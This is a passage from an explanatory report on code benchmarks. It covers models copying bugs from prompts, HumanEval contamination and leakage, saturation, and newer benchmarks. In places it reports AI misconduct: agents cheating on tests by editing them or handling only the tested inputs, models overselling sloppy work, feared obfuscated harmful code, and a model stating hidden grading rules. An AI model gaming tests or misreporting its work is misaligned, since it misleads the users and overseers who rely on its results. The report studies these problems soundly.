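The cause seems to be nearly the opposite of the one proposed for Codex, so this result doesn't replicate the Codex result. When Dinh and colleagues read the best model's failures, they found that in about 90% of cases it had continued much as it would have after correct code, whereas Codex supposedly detected the poor quality of its examples and matched it. The test's design also partly explains the very low scores. Dinh and colleagues kept only changes that break the reference solution, so a model that continues as if the code were correct will usually fail.

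### Would larger models be worse?

Chen and colleagues concluded from their graph that the misalignment would probably persist, and even get worse, with more data, parameters and training. Shah suggests this would happen because larger models are presumably better at picking up the link between earlier bugs and later ones.

How well the graph supports this depends on the measure used. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) classes the result as "unwanted imitation" but points out that larger Codex models still solved more problems after buggy examples than smaller ones did. Only the gap between scores after buggy and correct examples got worse with size. A gap in percentage points tends to widen as models improve, because a model that solves 5% of problems can't lose more than five points. In the table above, the larger model of each family loses more points but keeps a larger share of its score, so the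 same data could support a forecast that the problem will grow with model size or one that it will shrink.

The forecast also extrapolates from one family of models with at most 12 billion parameters, all trained only to continue text. Developers now also train models to follow instructions, which could weaken the tendency to match the preceding text.

### Evidence from newer models

There is little evidence on whether it has done so. None of the studies below repeats the Codex experiment on a current model, and the closest ones concern security flaws, which ordinary tests often miss.

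*A.S.E 2.0* (Yu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses 145 tasks drawn from real security flaws in 51 software projects. In each task, a model has to rewrite a missing piece of a program, and the instructions don't mention security. The new code has to pass functional tests and then withstand a working attack. Across six models, including GPT-5.4, adding one example with the same weakness to the prompt raised the share of working but exploitable answers by 6.3 percentage points. This happened even when the prompt also contained the project's own safeguard.

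In one task, GPT-5.4 had to write the part of an image reader that handles GIF dimensions. With four kinds of context that lacked a check for zero width, its code passed the tests but was vulnerable to the attack in every run. When the context included another image reader with such a check, the model copied the check and its code was secure in every run, so it could evidently write the safe version. But the model was never told that the code had to resist attack, so this is weak evidence on the fourth condition.

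*SoK* (2025) concludes the opposite, that models do not learn vulnerabilities from an example in the prompt. In its test, six models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o3, received either the flawed or the repaired version of 200 functions. The flawed versions led to 1.0 to 5.5% more vulnerable output, which was not statistically significant. But with 200 functions per version and about 45% of outputs vulnerable, the difference for a single model would have to reach nearly 10 points to be significant. The test could easily have missed an effect as large as the one Yu and colleagues measured.

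Models also repeat bugs that aren't in the prompt. In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) gave seven models real Java code up to a line that programmers had once got wrong. On average, 44% of the models' bugs were identical to the programmers' original bug, and for GPT-4o it was 83%. The prompts stopped before the bug, so the models had probably memorised it. Al-Kaswan and colleagues found that small open models wrote the buggy version of a line far more often than the fix, especially if the buggy version was in their training data. Both results fit the prediction that models would add flaws even after good prompts.

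Following instructions can also lead a model to write worse code. In *Obey, Diverge, Collapse* (2026), models had to repair a faulty program with the help of a person's diagnosis. The open models made fewer successful repairs when given a confident but wrong diagnosis than when given none.

### Proposed remedies

Chen and colleagues suggested removing buggy and insecure code from the training data. Alternatively, developers could keep it, label all the code by quality, and ask for the "high quality" label when using the model. A third proposal was further training on bug-free code. People rarely write such code reliably, so developers might have to use automatic analysis to select it. The last proposal was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. Tests and verification tools would help the raters judge code.

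*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) includes an early trial of RLHF on code models. It confirms that buggy code in the prompt typically lowers performance. RLHF improved the larger models' ordinary HumanEval scores, but when the prompt contained buggy code, the trained models did no better than the originals, even after a search for the best sampling settings. The trial was a weak test of the Codex paper's proposal because the human ratings covered almost no code. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is closer to that proposal, but none of these studies isolates its effect on copying bugs.

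### Two failures with different causes

Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models on insecure code and found that the models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. That training changed the model itself, whereas the Codex experiment changed only the prompt, and correct examples were enough to get better code. Codex also differs from agents that cheat on tests, for example by editing the tests or handling only the tested inputs, because cheating raises their scores, while copying bugs lowered Codex's. Cheating is closer to a risk described in the Codex paper. Chen and colleagues feared that a highly capable but misaligned model trained on user approval might write obfuscated code that looks good even on careful inspection but does something harmful. In both cases, training or the task rewards work that passes a check, whether or not it does what the user wanted.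 Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes a milder version, in which current models do sloppy work on tasks that are hard to check and then oversell it, but this is based on the impressions of the author and other users, not a controlled measurement.

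## What a HumanEval score shows about coding ability

A high HumanEval score is good evidence of strong coding ability only if success carries over to other languages and tasks, the problems were new to the model, and the score still separates better models from worse ones. The evidence on whether success carries over is mixed but fairly encouraging. However, it is now hard to be sure that any model hasn't seen the problems before, and the strongest models all score close to the maximum.

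### Other languages and other tasks

HumanEval tests only Python. Cassano, Gouwar and colleagues (2022), in *MultiPL-E*, extended it to 18 more languages with a set of small compilers, programs that translate code from one language to another. An ordinary compiler has to handle any program. These handle only the material around the missing function, since writing the function is the model's job, so each needs only about 200 lines of code. They translate four parts of a problem:

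- **The signature.** Languages such as C++ and Rust need a stated type for every input and output, so the compiler converts Python's optional type labels. Cassano and colleagues added labels to the few problems that lacked them.
- **The tests.** The compiler converts each input and expected output, and chooses a comparison that checks lists item by item. JavaScript has no standard equivalent of Python's tuple (a fixed sequence), so tuples and lists both become arrays.
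- **The worked examples in the docstring.** Their values change in the same way as those in the tests.
- **The wording.** One Python docstring asks about a "dictionary" and wants `True` or `False`. The Perl version asks about a "hash" and wants 1 or an empty string.

Three problems were left out because the compilers can't translate the helper functions in their prompts. Up to five more have no equivalent in some of the typed languages.

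Cassano and colleagues then tested code-davinci-002, a later Codex model trained on several languages. It solved 45.9% of the Python problems in one attempt, compared with 28.8% for the original Codex. It scored 2.3 points higher on JavaScript than on Python, but that difference was not statistically significant, and neither were the differences between its Python score and its scores on C++, Scala and TypeScript. It did worse on the other 14 languages, though it still scored above 40% on Java, PHP, Ruby, Rust and Lua.

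Not all other models shared this breadth. The open model InCoder did significantly better on Python than on every other language, so a Python score is a poor substitute for testing the language a user needs. Details of the translation also affect the score. When Cassano and colleagues left out the lines that name a Perl function's arguments, Codex's score fell by 8 points.

Other projects extended the benchmarks to more languages and tasks. HumanEval-X (2023) provides hand-written versions of the problems in C++, Java, JavaScript and Go. MBXP (2022) contains automatic conversions of MBPP, Google's larger set of short Python exercises, into more than ten languages. HumanEvalPack (2023) covers six languages and adds two tasks, repairing a faulty function and explaining a working one. On average across those six languages, GPT-4 wrote about 78% of the functions correctly but repaired about 48%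 of the faulty ones.

A Python score also doesn't measure how well a model translates code. In *Unraveling the Potential of Large Language Models in Code Translation*, Tao, Yu and colleagues (2024) wrote solutions to all 164 problems in 14 languages and asked models to translate them from one language to another. CodeLlama with 13 billion parameters succeeded 86% of the time when translating into Python and 67% when translating from it. StarCoderBase, which wasn't trained on Swift, turned 80% of the Swift solutions into working Python but only 34% of the Python solutions into working Swift.

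The best evidence that success on HumanEval carries over to new problems comes from Matton, Sherborne and colleagues (2024), in *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets*. They commissioned LBPP, a set of 161 new Python problems in the style of HumanEval, and asked the writers for problems that a strong model couldn't solve. Scores on the two benchmarks were strongly correlated across 28 models. But the models' HumanEval scores ranged from 17% to 92%, so the correlation mostly shows that HumanEval separates weak models from strong ones.

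All of these tests use short, self-contained functions. Software work also involves large codebases and requirements that tests may not check. In *Beyond Passing Tests*, Kadam (2026) ran current models as agents on SusVibes, a benchmark of changes to real software projects. Frontier agents wrote working but insecure code on about four in ten tasks.

### Had the model seen the problems?

Contamination is the presence of benchmark problems, their solutions or close equivalents in a model's training data. OpenAI had not published the later Codex's training data, so Cassano and colleagues acknowledged that it might have included HumanEval's Python solutions. But the translated problems were new, and Codex did as well on some of them as on the originals. The researchers took this as a sign that any contamination had little effect.

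Equal scores on the original and translated problems are weak evidence against memorisation, because a translated problem keeps its docstring, its examples and, most importantly, its algorithm. A model that remembers the Python solution could write the same steps in JavaScript. Models can often do this when given the solution, as Tao and colleagues found with CodeLlama, which produced working JavaScript for 73% of the problems. Equal scores therefore rule out only the simplest kind of memorisation, in which a model can repeat the Python text but can't adapt it. Remembered Python solutions may also partly explain why translation into Python works so well in Tao and colleagues' own comparison.

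A more direct test is to search the training data. Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024), in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, searched for HumanEval's reference solutions in The Pile and The Stack, two public collections that developers use for training. For each solution, they selected the 500 passages with the most similar text, then compared those passages again with a plagiarism detector that ignores variable names. They found perfect matches in The Pile for 12.2% of the solutions and in The Stack for 18.9%, even though The Stack's creators had already removed text that matched HumanEval.

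StarCoderBase solved 64.5% of the HumanEval problems whose solutions had a match in The Stack, its training data, and 22.6% of the others. Leakage may not explain all of that gap, because short, easy solutions are also more likely to have a match in a huge collection. Riddell and colleagues could check this on MBPP, where StarCoderBase solved 71.2% of the matched problems. CodeGen-NL, whose training data lacked nearly all of the matched solutions, solved 11.5% of those problems, below its overall 19.6%, so the matched problems weren't easier. The same check wouldn't work on HumanEval, because 16 of its 20 matches in The Pile, CodeGen-NL's training data, also appear in The Stack.

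The counts could be too high, because the plagiarism detector rated two functions as a perfect match even though one counts the numbers that are at least zero and the other counts those that are at most zero. They could also be too low, because Riddell and colleagues searched only parts of each collection and looked for only one correct solution per problem.

Copies of the benchmark have also spread since 2021. Matton and colleagues searched public GitHub repositories by keyword and found each HumanEval prompt at least 43 times, with a median of 99 per prompt.

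#### Copies that filters miss

Developers usually remove leaked problems by searching for matching text, which misses reworded problems. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for semantic duplicates. These are items worded differently from a test problem but similar enough that learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. Every MBPP problem they checked had at least one. Seven published or standard filtering methods together would have removed only 0.57% of the MBPP duplicates.

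They also trained Olmo 3 on artificial duplicates of half of MBPP, using HumanEval as a control whose score they expected to stay flat. It rose from 55.3% to 67.0%. Training on exact copies of the MBPP problems produced no such gain. Practice on varied versions of short Python exercises may teach a skill that helps with others like them. That is real but narrow learning, and it can raise a HumanEval score without any HumanEval problem in the training data.

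Matton and colleagues saw something similar with Evol-Instruct, a popular collection of model-written exercises that includes close equivalents of HumanEval problems. Adding it to the training data for Cohere's Command R raised the HumanEval score by 9% and left the LBPP score unchanged. But LBPP is harder, so practice on easy exercises might not have raised that score even if none of them had closely matched HumanEval problems.

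#### Does contamination always inflate scores?

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Contamination Means Overestimation?*, tested whether it matters how test data leaks into training. A training set might contain only the inputs of a test, only the outputs, both in separate places, or both together. For two large models, LLaMA and StarCoder, only leaking inputs and outputs together raised scores, by 6% to 22% on code generation. Even this kind of leak had no significant effect on smaller models that were then trained extensively on the task.

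These results come from other datasets, and Yang and colleagues measured how closely the output resembled a reference text, not whether the code worked. They still raise concerns about HumanEval, because OpenAI's file stores each prompt and its reference solution in the same record, so a copied file leaks them together.

### Base models that wrote out the test set

The clearest evidence that HumanEval problems have leaked dates from November 2026. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave four public base models three solved examples and one HumanEval problem. They then disabled the rules that normally stop a model at the end of its answer, so it could keep writing.

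After solving problem 66, Baidu's model ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out problems 67 to 70 in order, with their docstrings and reference solutions. None of them had appeared in the prompt. The model even reproduced the original misspelling of "example" as "examble" in problem 67.

Qin and colleagues counted a problem as leaked only if the output contained its complete prompt and complete reference solution, ignoring differences in capitalization and spacing, so a different working solution didn't count. The table shows how many problems met this standard and how each model's score changed when leaked problems earned no credit.

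| Base model | Problems leaked | HumanEval score | Score with leaked problems counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | 96.3% | 100.0% | 3.66% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Base | 73.8% | 98.8% | 25.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 9.1% | 76.4% | 67.8% |
| Hy3-preview-Base | 6.7% | 88.7% | 82.6% |

ERNIE's adjusted score of 3.66% almost certainly understates its ability. Of the 164 problems, 158 had leaked, and the score counts only the other six, all of which ERNIE solved. This assumes that ERNIE would have failed every leaked problem if it had been new, which is very unlikely for a model that does well on other benchmarks. Under this rule, a model that had memorised the whole set would score zero however good it was. The adjustment shows how much of the original score lacks independent support, which for ERNIE is nearly all of it.

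The low figures in the table don't prove that the training data was clean, either. The test detects only text that a model reproduces, and its standard for a match is strict. When Qin and colleagues counted matches to the prompt alone, without also requiring the reference solution, DeepSeek's model reproduced 22.0% of the HumanEval prompts.

ERNIE and MiMo had memorised the problems in HumanEval+, the version with many more tests, as thoroughly as those in HumanEval. When only prompts were counted, ERNIE reproduced 98.8% of HumanEval+ and MiMo 72.0%. By the same strict standard, the figures were only 6.1% and 7.9%, because a match had to include the reference solutions, which were rewritten for HumanEval+, and the models had memorised the older ones.

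Both models scored about 85% on HumanEval+, well below their HumanEval scores. Even a model that had memorized all the original reference solutions would get less than a perfect score, because some of those solutions contain errors that the stricter tests were built to catch. The lower scores therefore don't show that the models solved the problems without recalling the original answers.

Leakage can also distort comparisons between methods. Kadam tested techniques meant to improve the quality of generated code. On the two models that were best at the start, almost all of the techniques lowered the HumanEval+ score, in one case by 9.94 points. On contests held after the models' training ended, none clearly changed correctness. Kadam considers HumanEval+ "likely contaminated". If it is, a technique could lower the score by moving a model away from remembered answers, without making the model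 worse on new problems.

### Scores near the maximum

Three years after the original Codex, developers were announcing scores above 90%. The table shows the developers' figures alongside those Matton and colleagues measured in 2024.

| Date | Model | Developer's figure | Matton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | Codex (12 billion parameters) | 28.8% | not tested |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 67.0% | 82% |
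| March 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 84.9% | 84% |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | 90.2% | 90% |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 92.0% | 88% |

The rise is far too large to be explained by differences in method, but small steps within it may be. The Codex figure is an average over many samples from a model that continued the code directly, while the later figures come from chat models that received the task as a request. Scores for GPT-4 alone vary widely. OpenAI reported 67.0%, Liu and colleagues measured 88.4% later the same year, and Matton and colleagues measured 82%. OpenAI released several versions under that name, so both the model and the harness may have changed.

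By 2024 the benchmark was close to saturation, where scores are too near the maximum to distinguish good models. The scores that developers reported for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet differ by 1.8 points, or three problems. If the 164 problems are a random sample of similar tasks, a score of 90% has a standard error of about 2.3 points, which is larger than that difference.

Models with similar HumanEval scores can differ more on harder problems. Matton and colleagues reported HumanEval scores of 92% for Mistral Large, 90% for GPT-4o and 88% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On LBPP, a harder benchmark, the order reversed, with Claude scoring 64%, GPT-4o 63% and Mistral Large 50%. Mistral Large may have benefited more from leaked problems, or HumanEval may have been too easy to show its weaknesses, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

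Stricter tests delayed saturation but didn't prevent it. When Jadhav and colleagues varied the prompts on HumanEval+, the best scores of GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1 and o3-mini were 90.2%, 90.9% and 91.5%. The lowest and highest of these scores differ by only two problems, although GPT-4.1 is a larger and generally stronger model than GPT-4.1-mini.

### Who still reports HumanEval

In 2026, HumanEval appears mainly in reports on base models and small open models. It takes little compute to run, and completing a function suits a base model that can't reliably follow instructions. It also still distinguishes weaker models from one another. In *Think Twice* (2026), a report on a family of small models, the HumanEval+ scores of the base models range from 7.9% to 53.0%.

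Allowing repeated attempts can remove much of this spread. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) reports that the Italian model EngGPT2 scores 45.2% with one attempt and 92.0% with eight. On pass@8, a better model could therefore beat EngGPT2 by at most 8 percentage points, even though EngGPT2 fails more than half of its first attempts.

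Evaluation methods also still differ. *No Second Run* (November 2026), a report on a new base model, averages results over four samples per problem on HumanEval, HumanEval+ and MultiPL-E. For one competitor, a Gemma model that was especially sensitive to prompting, it reports the best result from several set-ups. This gives Gemma an advantage and makes the comparison uneven.

The leaks Qin and colleagues found were also in base models. ERNIE leads DeepSeek's model by 24 points on HumanEval, but the scores don't show how much of that lead is due to skill. The benchmark is therefore mostly useful for following a single model through training, or for comparing models whose developers have published and checked their training data.

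### The benchmarks that followed

Researchers have replaced HumanEval with newer benchmarks. LiveCodeBench keeps adding recent contest problems, so testers can choose ones published after a model's training ended. SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix problems that users reported in Python projects on GitHub, and it became the usual measure of coding agents. Its most cited version, SWE-bench Verified, consists of tasks checked by hand.

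SWE-bench Verified has now followed the same course. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* called it "increasingly contaminated" and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. By 1 September 2026, according to Kadam, the leading system had reached 97% on SWE-bench Verified. The research group Epoch AI labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

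Models may also have memorised parts of newer tests. Qin and colleagues ran two models on 89 tasks from DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software projects, and on altered versions of the same tasks. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score fell from 75.8% on the originals to 62.5% on the altered versions, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. The altered tasks may be harder, so these drops are weak evidence of memorisation. A second experiment gives stronger evidence. On 9 of 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench, which tests agents that work through a command line, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated grading rules that appeared only in the hidden tests. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, did so on one. An automatic judge made these counts, but in one case the model listed all four vocal ranges that the hidden test of a music task checks, none of which appear in the instructions.
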